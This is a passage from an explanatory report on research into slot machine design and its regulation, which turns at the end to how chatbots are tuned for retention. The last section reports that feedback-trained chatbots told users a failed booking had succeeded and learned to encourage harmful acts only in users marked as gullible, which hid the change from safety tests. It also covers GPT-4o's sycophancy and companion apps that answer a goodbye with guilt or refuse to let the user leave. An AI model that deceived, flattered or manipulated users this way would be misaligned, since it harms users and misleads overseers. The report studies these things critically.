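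The researchers then had students who were new to slot machines play the real game, and measured small changes in how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of arousal. In the 40 students with usable recordings, disguised losses produced about the same response as wins, and both produced a larger response than ordinary losses. The type of result explained about 8% of the variation in this response. Heart rate did differ between disguised losses and real wins, slowing most after real wins.

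Players also miscount their wins when losses are disguised. Jensen, Dixon and colleagues (2013), in *Misinterpreting 'winning' in multiline slot machine games*, asked 47 novices to play 200 spins on a real machine and then estimate how often they had won. Those who had seen more disguised losses gave higher estimates. When the novices described their spins aloud, most called these losses wins. In a second experiment in Jensen's thesis, *Winning While Losing on Multiline Slot Machine Games* (2011), people still remembered more wins from the game with more disguised losses, even though the games had the same number of real wins and the same returns.

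This is the strongest result about any of these features because the experimenters could check whether players were factually wrong. Players who overestimate how often they won have a reason to think the game is going better than it is. It is less clear whether this mistake keeps people playing.

Graydon, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Gambling despite financial loss*, tested whether losses disguised as wins keep people gambling longer. Each of 132 experienced gamblers played 100 spins on a game with few, a moderate number or many disguised losses, and then chose when to stop during a losing streak. Higher-risk gamblers kept playing longest after the moderate version, whereas people without gambling problems kept playing longest after the version with the fewest disguised losses. The result for higher-risk gamblers needs to be replicated because there were only 24 of them, or about eight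 for each version. If the result for people without gambling problems is right, adding disguised losses made them stop sooner.

### Sound and speed

Celebratory sounds help disguise losses as wins. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, tested 96 gamblers, most of them recruited at the entrance to an Ontario slots venue. Everyone played 200 spins with sound and 200 without. Each set of 200 contained 28 wins, 28 losses disguised as wins and 144 ordinary losses.

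Players won 28 times both with and without sound, but they estimated 36 wins with the sound on and 33 with it off. Celebratory animations still accompanied every payout when the sound was off. Players' skin responses were larger with sound, and 66 of the 91 who stated a preference preferred the sound on. Players rated play with sound as slightly more exciting but no more pleasant. Since the number of spins was fixed, the experiment could not show whether sound makes people play longer.

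Changing the sound can also correct the impression that a disguised loss is a win. Gamblers usually pause longer after a win than after a loss. When Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, played a negative sound after disguised losses, the pauses that followed became more like those after ordinary losses.

The effect of speed is harder to isolate. Loba and colleagues (2001) compared a fast game with sound to a slow, silent one, and pathological gamblers found the slow game less enjoyable and exciting. The experiment changed both features at once, so either could have been responsible. Comparisons between different kinds of gambling have the same problem. Researchers generally regard fast, continuous games as the most harmful, but these games also tend to have elaborate displays and frequent small payouts.

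Expected loss per hour rises in proportion to the speed of play, even if speed has no psychological effect on the player. But the total loss depends on how people decide to stop. People who play for a set time can expect to lose twice as much on a machine that runs twice as fast. If they instead stop after losing a set amount, they lose the same on both machines and finish sooner on the faster one. A faster game is therefore most dangerous for people who keep to neither limit.

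Laboratory studies may understate the effect of speed because experimenters slow the games down to record bodily responses. In the 2010 study of disguised losses, players waited about six seconds after each result and averaged 138 spins in half an hour, less than a quarter of the pace Harrigan and Dixon measured on video slots.

### Absorbed play

Researchers have tried to measure the "machine zone" that players described to Schüll. They call it "dark flow", after "flow", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity. In *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (2017), Dixon, Stange and colleagues asked 153 regular slot players at an Ontario casino how far they agreed with statements such as "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me".

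Each person played 250 spins on a 20-line game and 250 on a one-line game. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and returned 92.4% of the money staked. In an earlier study, 94% of players preferred 20 lines, but they had staked 20 times as much on that version, so they might have liked the larger stakes. With equal stakes, players still overwhelmingly preferred the 20-line game and enjoyed it more.

| Result of a spin | 20-line game | One-line game |
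|---|---|---|
| No payout | 168 | 237 |
| Loss disguised as a win | 49 | 0 |
| Win of up to 80 cents | 21 | 2 |
| Win of $1 or more | 12 | 11 |

Absorption was related to the severity of gambling problems in both games, but more strongly in the 20-line game, where it was also strongly correlated with symptoms of depression. Dixon and colleagues suggest that some people play for relief as much as for excitement, because constant small rewards interrupt unhappy thoughts.

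The effect can't be attributed entirely to disguised losses, because the table shows that the 20-line game also had more real wins, 33 against 13 in the other game. Players might simply have liked winning more often. The direction of causation behind the correlations is also unclear. Depressed people may seek out absorbing games, and heavy losses may make people depressed, and both could be true of the same person.

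### What an hour in a laboratory cannot show

Gambling disorder develops over months or years, but most of these experiments lasted about an hour. Researchers could test directly whether a feature causes the disorder by randomly assigning people to machines of different intensity and letting them gamble with their own money for a long time, but ethics committees are unlikely to approve such a study.

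The stakes in the experiments were very small. Pisklak's students could earn at most $9.50. The novices who played Lobstermania put $200 of the researchers' money into the machine, but could take home at most $30, including their fee. This could make the features look weaker than they are, because chasing losses is a large part of problem gambling and the participants had no serious losses to chase. It could also make the features look stronger than they are, because continuing cost participants almost nothing.

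Many participants were students with little experience of slot machines, and several studies excluded people who probably had a gambling disorder. These exclusions have good ethical reasons, but they leave out the people regulators worry about most. Pisklak has asked for tests on problem gamblers. In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, Pisklak said that casinos have many other ways to keep people gambling, even if near misses are not one of them for most players.

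Gambling industry funding is another concern. Clark's research centre at the University of British Columbia, for instance, has received funding from the provincial lottery corporation, which manages gambling there. Clark's results are unfavourable to slot machines, so funding does not simply determine findings. It may have more influence on which questions researchers ask and who gets access to real machines and players' records.

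Studies outside the laboratory can follow real gamblers, but those gamblers choose which games they play. Barton and colleagues cite research finding that people who sought treatment had developed problems sooner after taking up machines than after taking up other forms of gambling. They also cite evidence that machines attract a larger share of people with depression. The second finding weakens the first, because people who were already vulnerable might have developed problems quickly with any game. Evaluations of changes in the law can partly avoid this problem, since a new rule changes the machine for everyone at once.

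### How much of the harm and the money

The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling estimated in 2024 that about 80 million adults worldwide have gambling disorder or problematic gambling. It put the rate at 15.8% among adults who play online casino or slot games, compared with 8.9% among those who bet on sports. Many people gamble on more than one product, so these rates don't show how many cases slot games caused.

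Estimates also vary between surveys. The Gambling Commission's new survey found that 2.5% of adults in Great Britain scored in the problem gambling range in 2023, several times the figure in earlier health surveys. At least part of the rise came from the change in method.

Gaming machines bring in most of the money at many casinos. According to Barton and colleagues, they produced about 71% of casino revenue in Atlantic City in 2015 and about 63% in Nevada at around the same time. The share that comes from people with gambling problems is much harder to measure. *Harrigan presentation to the 2010 NH Gambling Commission* (2012) put it at 60% of slot revenue in Ontario. That figure is old, and such estimates usually depend on people remembering what they spent, so it is a poor guide to any casino today.

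Even a reliable estimate that people with gambling problems account for 60% of slot revenue would not show whether the machine or the person is chiefly responsible for the problem. If these people made up a tenth of players, each would be spending 13.5 times as much as the average other player. But spending too much is part of what it means to have a gambling problem, so we would expect their share of revenue to be high in either case. A casino with that share would still have a financial incentive to keep them gambling, because it would lose a great deal of money if they recovered.

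### The person or the machine

Some evidence supports the American Gaming Association's view that the problem lies "within the individuals". Most people who play slot machines never develop a disorder, although they see the same near misses and hear the same chimes as those who do. Clark and colleagues estimate that gambling becomes dysfunctional for 1% to 5% of people. People also differ in depression and mistaken beliefs about luck before they first play a machine. The best-known claim about design, that near misses keep people playing, has also held up poorly when researchers tried to replicate it.

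However, a product can cause many cases of a disorder even if few of its users develop it. If 1% of people would develop gambling problems without slot machines and 2% do with them, the machines cause half the cases, even though 98% of people have no gambling problem. A machine's design can also affect some people more than others. Higher-risk gamblers in Graydon's study responded to disguised losses differently from other players, and the link between absorption and gambling problems was stronger in the 20-line game. Neither result is strong, but both are what we would expect if some designs affect vulnerable people most.

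The industry's argument is also a weaker case against regulation than it seems. Although a regulator cannot change who is prone to depression, it can change a machine's sounds, speed or number of lines. Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it reduces everyone else's enjoyment. A regulator can study both without first deciding how much of the blame belongs to the player.

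## Have limits on machine design reduced harm?

Besides checking that machines are fair, some governments have limited how fast they play, how much they can take or who may use them. Researchers can compare gambling before and after such a rule, over months or years and with people's own money at stake. The main weakness is that other things change in the same period, such as taxes or the number of people who gamble on their phones.

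The clearest fall in harm followed Norway's decision to remove its slot machines altogether. The evidence for smaller changes is much weaker.

### Norway removes its slot machines

In 2001, over 100 private operators ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway, in places such as shopping centres, grocery stores and bus stations. The government decided to give the state-owned company Norsk Tipping a monopoly on gaming machines. The government banned machines from accepting banknotes in July 2006 and removed the old machines at the end of June 2007.

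The replacement machines, called Multix, were introduced mainly from 2009, and there were about a fifth as many as the old machines. Players must use a personal card, which allows Norsk Tipping to enforce a maximum loss. They can also set lower limits or exclude themselves, and according to *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior*, they cannot reverse an exclusion for at least 100 days.

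*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) combined telephone surveys of about 28,000 people. The table gives its estimates of the share who had taken part in each kind of gambling in the past year.

| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or Multix | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
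| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |

Some people probably switched to bingo halls, which still had similar machines, or to foreign websites. But the increases in bingo hall and foreign website gambling were tiny compared with the 17-point fall in slot play.

Some of the money spent on slot machines in Norway seems to have moved to other gambling. The country's gambling industry kept 11.7 billion kroner in 2005, of which 45%, or about 5.3 billion, came from slot machines. By 2008 the industry's total had fallen to 7.9 billion. If slot machines earned practically nothing that year, other gambling had grown by about 1.5 billion kroner, replacing a little over a quarter of the lost slot machine revenue. Some of that growth might have happened anyway.

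Several measures of harm improved. Calls to the national helpline fell by 69%, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008. A study that interviewed 1,293 former slot players before and after the ban found that they gambled less often and had fewer problems afterwards. Surveys classed 5.5% of people as moderate-risk or problem gamblers in 2005, 3.6% in 2008 and 3.0% in 2013, although the survey methods varied. The share had risen again to 4.5% by 2019, after a large increase in gambling on phones.

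These figures have some weaknesses. In 2010 only about 10% of the people the surveyors tried to reach took part. The Norwegian Gaming Authority commissioned the surveys, and at least one author was affiliated with it. Gambling also declined in Sweden and Denmark without the same reform, but a general decline can't explain why slot play almost disappeared in Norway. The study of former slot players also does not depend on comparing different samples.

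In 2008 Norway had removed its old machines and most of the new ones had not arrived, so the improvement by then is evidence for removing machines, not for player cards or loss limits. Slot play stayed low after the new Multix machines arrived, but there were so few of them that it might have stayed low without any limits.

### Betting-shop machines in Britain

Until 2019, customers in British betting shops could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds on electronic terminals, usually on roulette. The government cut the maximum to £2 on 1 April that year. Single-zero roulette keeps an average of 2.7% of the money staked, so the expected loss for someone who bet the maximum every 20 seconds fell from £486 an hour to less than £10.

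However, the cut did not affect the slot games on the same terminals, which had a maximum stake of £2 and a minimum of 2.5 seconds a spin. If the machine kept 8% of stakes, a player who bet the maximum without pause would lose about £230 an hour, which is less than half the old figure for roulette but far more than the new one.

Paddy Power and Betfred also tried to offer similar bets outside the machines, introducing roulette-style games at the counter with stakes of up to £500. They withdrew the games after the Gambling Commission intervened. The stake limit applied only to the machines and, like Nevada's ban on one kind of near miss, did not cover a close substitute.

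Revenue from the machines fell sharply, and William Hill announced plans to close about 700 shops. It is much harder to tell what happened to harm, because the pandemic shut all betting shops less than a year later, making a simple comparison of the years before and after unreliable.

A low maximum stake does not guarantee low losses. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the average session on a betting-shop machine cost the customer £12.48 over 132 spins, or 9.5p a spin. The average online slot session cost £3.82 over 124 spins, or 3.1p a spin, even though most adults can stake up to £5 online. Average losses depend on the hold and on how much people usually bet, and a maximum stake affects only people who would otherwise bet more.

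### Britain's 2021 rules for online slots

In October 2021 Britain restricted the design of online slots. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), the main bans were on spins shorter than 2.5 seconds, autoplay, features that speed up play or give an illusion of control, and celebrations of payouts no larger than the stake. Games also had to show players how long they had been playing and how much they had won or lost.

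The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* used surveys and data from a sample of operators to compare the six months before the change with the six months after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Spins with stakes above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts losing over £200 a month | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Accounts losing over £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |
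| Sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Total spins in six months | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |

The averages support the Commission's conclusion that play had become less intense. Dividing spins by sessions gives about 182 spins a session before the change and 155 after. Players did not raise their stakes to make up for slower games.

But total play increased. Because there were 20% more sessions, the number lasting over an hour rose by about 6%, even though their share fell. The Commission also found that slot revenue continued to grow. Existing players may well have been gambling less intensely if the extra sessions came from new customers, but little had improved if existing players had split their gambling into more sessions. The published averages don't show which happened.

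The Commission acknowledges that other changes at the time make the effect harder to isolate. Some companies had already adopted many of the new rules voluntarily, which would make the rules look less effective, and some had introduced their own maximum stakes, which would make the rules look more effective. The comparison also sets a spring and summer against an autumn and winter that included a wave of Covid.

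The Commission found no sizeable shift to other gambling products and no evidence of a move to unlicensed sites, although licensed operators' records would be a poor way to detect such a move. It could not assess the effect on problem gambling because the national health survey had changed its method. In May 2022, people in the industry quoted in Vixio's *UK Slot Design Limits Questionable, Says Panel* (2022) said the rules had done little to limit harm and might have made the games more fun.

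The 2.5-second minimum spin time was never likely to have a large effect, because it stops only the fastest play. It still allows 1,440 spins an hour, more than the 1,200 that Harrigan and Dixon timed on ordinary video slots in Ontario.

### The 2025 caps on online stakes

Britain next limited stakes on online slots. A £5 maximum for all adults began on 9 April 2025, and a £2 maximum for those aged 18 to 24 on 21 May, according to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*. The UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* had favoured a single flat limit, partly because it would be easy for operators to apply and for customers to understand.

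The table compares the Commission's figures for the last quarter before the caps with those for the same quarter a year later. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Online slots | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players' total losses | £689 million | £773 million |
| Spins | 23.4 billion | 25.1 billion |
| Average monthly active accounts | 4.5 million | 4.8 million |
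| Sessions longer than an hour | 10.1 million | 8.9 million |
| Loss per session | £4.01 | £3.82 |
| Loss per spin | 2.9p | 3.1p |
| Loss per active account per month | £51 | £54 |

Losses grew by 11% in the year before the caps and by 12% in the year after, so the caps had no visible effect on total losses.

Loss per session fell only because the number of recorded sessions rose by 18%. Some operators changed how they measure session length during the year, which affects both the session count and the fall in long sessions. Losses per spin and per account, which do not depend on how operators define a session, both rose.

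The caps could still have protected a small number of people from very large losses. Only 3.3% of spins were above £2 after the 2021 rules, so even fewer can have been above £5. At 1,440 spins an hour and an 8% hold, someone staking £100 a spin would lose £11,520 an hour on average, compared with £576 at £5. To find out how much the caps helped, researchers need to compare the number of accounts with very large losses before and after the caps, because national averages will not show this.

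It is also unclear whether players moved elsewhere. *UK gambling yield up 4% to £17.5bn* (Evans, 2026) reports that revenue from machines in arcades rose by 10.7% to £800.1 million in 2025/26, but those figures do not show where the customers came from. The Commission has stopped publishing its quarterly dataset, which ends in March 2026. The National Centre for Social Research's independent evaluation of the wider gambling reforms is due by the end of 2026.

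### Australia's bet limits and player cards

Sharpe, Walker and colleagues (2005) ran something closer to an experiment in Australia, putting modified machines in ordinary clubs and hotels and observing 779 people playing. One version lowered the maximum bet from A$10 to A$1, another slowed the reels, and a third did not take large banknotes. People who played the machines with the A$1 limit played for less time and lost less money. Of the three changes, the researchers judged only the lower bet limit likely to help problem gamblers.

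This is good evidence for a low bet limit because people were playing in real venues. But they could walk to an unmodified machine afterwards, and the study was too short to measure gambling disorder. The gambling industry also funded the research, although it would not have wanted this result.

In 2010 the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, recommended limiting bets to A$1 and introducing a system that holds players to limits they set in advance. The federal government promised that year to make limit-setting compulsory, but abandoned the plan in 2012 after a campaign by clubs.

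The states have since taken up the idea of mandatory cards, but by the end of 2025 none had imposed binding loss limits in all its hotels and clubs. Tasmania announced a card in 2022 with default loss limits of A$100 a day and A$5,000 a year, then deferred it in 2024. A trial of cashless play in New South Wales attracted few players. Victoria went furthest, requiring cards and preset limits on the machines at Crown Melbourne from December 2023 and starting a trial in some hotels and clubs in 2025.

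### Leaving the choice to the player

A hard limit applies whether or not the player wants it. Many governments prefer tools that leave the decision to the player, such as warnings and voluntary limits, which are less restrictive for people who gamble without problems.

Pop-up messages have a measurable but small effect. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied an online casino that began showing a message after 1,000 consecutive slot games. Of the sessions that reached 1,000 games, 5 of 4,220 ended there before the change and 45 of 4,205 did afterwards. The message made stopping about nine times as common, but almost 99% of sessions still continued. Some laws on chatbots rely on similar reminders to take a break.

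Simply displaying information may do even less. Britain's 2021 rules put the time played and the net result on the screen, but players' reported awareness and their ability to stop when they had intended to did not change. Awareness was already high, so it had little room to improve. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Research Says Available Information Is Not Informed Choice*, reports that later research for the regulator found a gap between information being present and players feeling informed.

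A return label can be accurate without showing players what an hour of play will cost them. A 92% return may sound generous, but the cost also depends on their stake and speed of play.

Few people set limits when they are voluntary. Victoria has offered voluntary limits on all its machines since 2015, but players have used the system for only a tiny fraction of their gambling. Confusing menus may be part of the reason. BIT (2025), a British behavioural research company, asked six people to find and set up such tools on five gambling sites. A test that small can identify obstacles, but finding out whether removing them leads more customers to set limits would require operators' records.

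Britain banned autoplay for online slots in 2021 and later, as the law firm Wiggin reports, for all online gambling products. The reasoning is that people can lose track of their gambling when the game bets for them. By contrast, the Nevada Gaming Control Board's 2026 standard for machines allows autoplay if the player deliberately switches it on.

Nevada's rule prevents players from starting autoplay by accident, but does little to protect them once it is running. The standard sets no maximum number of automatic games, no loss at which autoplay must stop and no minimum time between games. A player could therefore agree to autoplay once and then lose money for an hour without making another decision.

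That makes the British rule the stronger protection, but there is little evidence of how well it works. The Commission assessed the autoplay ban together with all the other 2021 changes. A ban could even speed up play for someone who presses the button faster than autoplay would. Researchers could test this by comparing the same players' speed and losses with and without autoplay.

### Which rules have the best evidence

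The evidence is strongest for removing most of the machines, because surveys, helpline calls and interviews with the same players all suggested that this reduced harm. It is also the most drastic policy, and it takes away a pastime from people who had no gambling problem.

A low maximum bet is the best-supported change to the machine itself. The Australian trial supports it, and limiting the size of each bet limits how much a player can lose on it. But the maximum must be close to what people usually bet. A £5 limit on a game where nearly all stakes are below £2 will not do much for the average player.

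Of the rules that lack good separate evidence, compulsory loss limits are the most promising. Limits on speed and stakes leave people free to play for longer, whereas a monthly loss limit holds however long they play. The limit works only if it applies across venues and websites, so it needs a card or account. It also has to suit people with very different incomes, since a loss that one person barely notices could leave another unable to pay the rent.

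The case for slower spins and for banning celebrations of losses is based mainly on laboratory studies and the modest British results. Both rules are cheap, and the British assessment found no significant loss of enjoyment, so they may be worth having even if they achieve little.

### The cost to governments

An effective limit reduces players' losses, and therefore operators' revenue and governments' tax income. This conflict between reducing harm and raising revenue is greatest for heavy gamblers, because a limit is most likely to affect them and they contribute far more revenue than others. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) has a section on the role of higher-spending customers in operators' business models.

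Britain's 2019 stake cut shows how the prospect of losing tax revenue can affect timing. The government planned to delay the cut until October of that year and to raise the duty on online gaming from 15% to 21% to replace the lost tax. After a minister resigned over the delay, the government brought the cut forward to April. It still raised the online duty, so the replacement revenue also came from gambling.

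That duty rose again in April 2026, from 21% to 40%, according to BusinessCloud. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) puts online casino revenue at £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026. If all of it were taxable, the duty would raise about £2.3 billion at the new rate, compared with £1.2 billion at the old one. The higher rate leaves operators with less profit from each pound a customer loses, but it nearly doubles the tax the Treasury loses for each pound by which a new limit reduces customers' losses.

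Opponents of reform have often argued that it would cause financial damage. In its 2023 white paper, the government expected its whole package of measures to cut the industry's revenue by about £812 million. Online casino revenue alone grew by about £735 million in 2025/26, despite the stake caps. Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling reforms estimated to have limited economic impact in new study* describes research by the National Institute of Economic and Social Research and the University of Glasgow that disputes claims of severe economic harm.

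In Australia, taxes on gaming machines pay for state services, and New South Wales alone collects more than A$2 billion a year from them. Clubs also use machine income to subsidise meals and sport, which gives them local support when they oppose new limits. Norway was in an easier position because private companies ran the old machines and a state-owned company would run the replacements. The private operators challenged the plan at three levels of court and lost.

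Governments can also make a limit easier for the industry to accept by applying it only to new machines. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*, reports that Britain will require time and loss limits on new machines in several common categories and ban features that speed up play. Existing machines are exempt. This spares venues the cost of replacing them, but venues that expect to earn less from the new machines have a reason to keep the old ones as long as they can.

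## How is a chatbot tuned for retention, and what does that do to users?

Designers set a slot machine's speed, sounds and prizes directly, so a government can specify limits on each of them. Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from training instead. Its makers decide what to measure, and training reinforces whatever replies raise that measure, including kinds that nobody planned.

### Where a preference for use comes from

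The most direct way to tune a chatbot for retention is to train a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, to predict whether the user will keep talking. Developers can also train on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. Ratings measure approval rather than use, but people tend to come back to a product they like.

A company can tune a chatbot for retention without rewarding retention in training. In an A/B test, the company gives different versions of the chatbot to different groups of customers and compares the results. If it always releases the version that brings the most people back, the product will drift further towards retention with every update.

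Features outside the model also affect retention. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) lists features typical of companion chatbots, including expressions of affection, memory of personal details, a consistent personality and messages the chatbot sends first. A chatbot that remembers a user's family and troubles is harder to replace with a rival, and one that sends messages first can reach someone who has stopped using it.

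### Chai's reward model

Chai is an app on which people talk with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explained how the company tuned it for retention. They took a language model with six billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained a much smaller reward model on records of real chats.

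The records already showed how users had reacted, so Chai did not have to pay anyone to judge the replies. In the most successful version, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least two more messages and did not press the button that asks for a different reply. For each new message from a user, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score:

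score = probability that the user keeps chatting and does not ask for another reply, given the conversation so far

The language model itself stayed the same. If it would end one reply in four with a friendly question, there is a 68% chance that at least one of four drafts ends that way. The app will tend to send that draft if such questions have kept people talking before.

Irvine and colleagues tested three reward models on separate groups of new users for thirty days. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

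| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative. If 10% of users would otherwise have come back on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to 13%.

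The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. A limit on session length could therefore fail to address much of what brought Chai's users back. Higher retention is also not in itself a sign of harm, since a large part of the gain came from a model used only to avoid replies people disliked. Chai did not report whether its users were better or worse off, or whether any of them wanted to use the app less.

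In shorter tests, which usually lasted twelve hours, a reward model trained on more data lengthened conversations by about 51%. (The abstract gives a figure of up to 70%, but the largest in the results is 54%, and that included a change of language model.) Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, so companies with many users have an advantage in this kind of tuning. Adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

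### Training on users' approval

Chai trained its reward model on what users did. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what can happen when a company trains on what users say they like. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot positive or negative feedback. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

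In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool returned an error, which the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them.

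Williams and colleagues then had only some users reward encouragement. A short background note described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. Such behaviour would barely change an average over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no deterioration either.

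Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment cannot show how many real people give such feedback. It does show that a small minority could be enough if the chatbot can recognise them. A real chatbot would not normally be told that a user is gullible, but it might be able to tell from its memory of earlier conversations.

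### The GPT-4o update

A milder case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

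OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's standard evaluations and a small A/B test with users looked good. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

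Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that users in the A/B test had preferred the version OpenAI chose, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI mentions only that it looks at ratings, preferences and "usage patterns" in such tests. OpenAI measured use, which Nevada does not require in its field tests, and by the employees' account counted a rise in the new version's favour.

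Withdrawing HH did not completely solve the problem. OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also seems to have considered too sycophantic, since he described "the last couple of" updates that way. The March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

GPT-4o had learned from users' preferences well before April. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning, but people liked them far more. Someone who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying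 too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

### OpenAI's goals since then

OpenAI promised to treat personality and similar problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025 OpenAI began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions, and said that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked".

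OpenAI also released GPT-5 that month, a less agreeable default model. Many users found it cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to the Journal. OpenAI told the newspaper that it balances users' feedback with expert review and had changed its training to keep that feedback from having too much influence.

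A daily-user target is an engagement target, but it is compatible with OpenAI's statement that the company does not judge success by time spent. Someone who opens ChatGPT every day counts as a daily user whether they use it for two minutes in the morning or talk to it all night.

OpenAI has also made decisions that lost it some loyal users. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite protests from people attached to the model. Only 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it each day, so the commercial loss was small.

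Commercial pressure on OpenAI has continued. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) said that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that cancelled subscriptions remained a problem. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that by December 2026 the company's priority had moved from gaining users to raising short-term revenue. This could reduce the pressure to raise user numbers, but it gives OpenAI more reason to keep its existing subscribers.

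Time spent may also become a poorer measure of reliance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that are always on and take over continuing tasks, which the company says gives people more time for what they care about. Someone could depend heavily on such an agent while rarely looking at it.

### Replies to goodbyes

A slot machine player who wants to stop just walks away, but some chatbot users say goodbye first. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 11.5% of conversations on the wellness app Flourish and 23.2% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

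To find out how companion apps respond to a goodbye, researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. Two of them classified the replies, counting a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

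| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. If people said goodbye on those apps as often as on Flourish or Cleverbot, 4% to 9% of all conversations would contain such a reply.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 adults read a goodbye and one of the replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. (The neutral reply differed slightly between the two experiments.)

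| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
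| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

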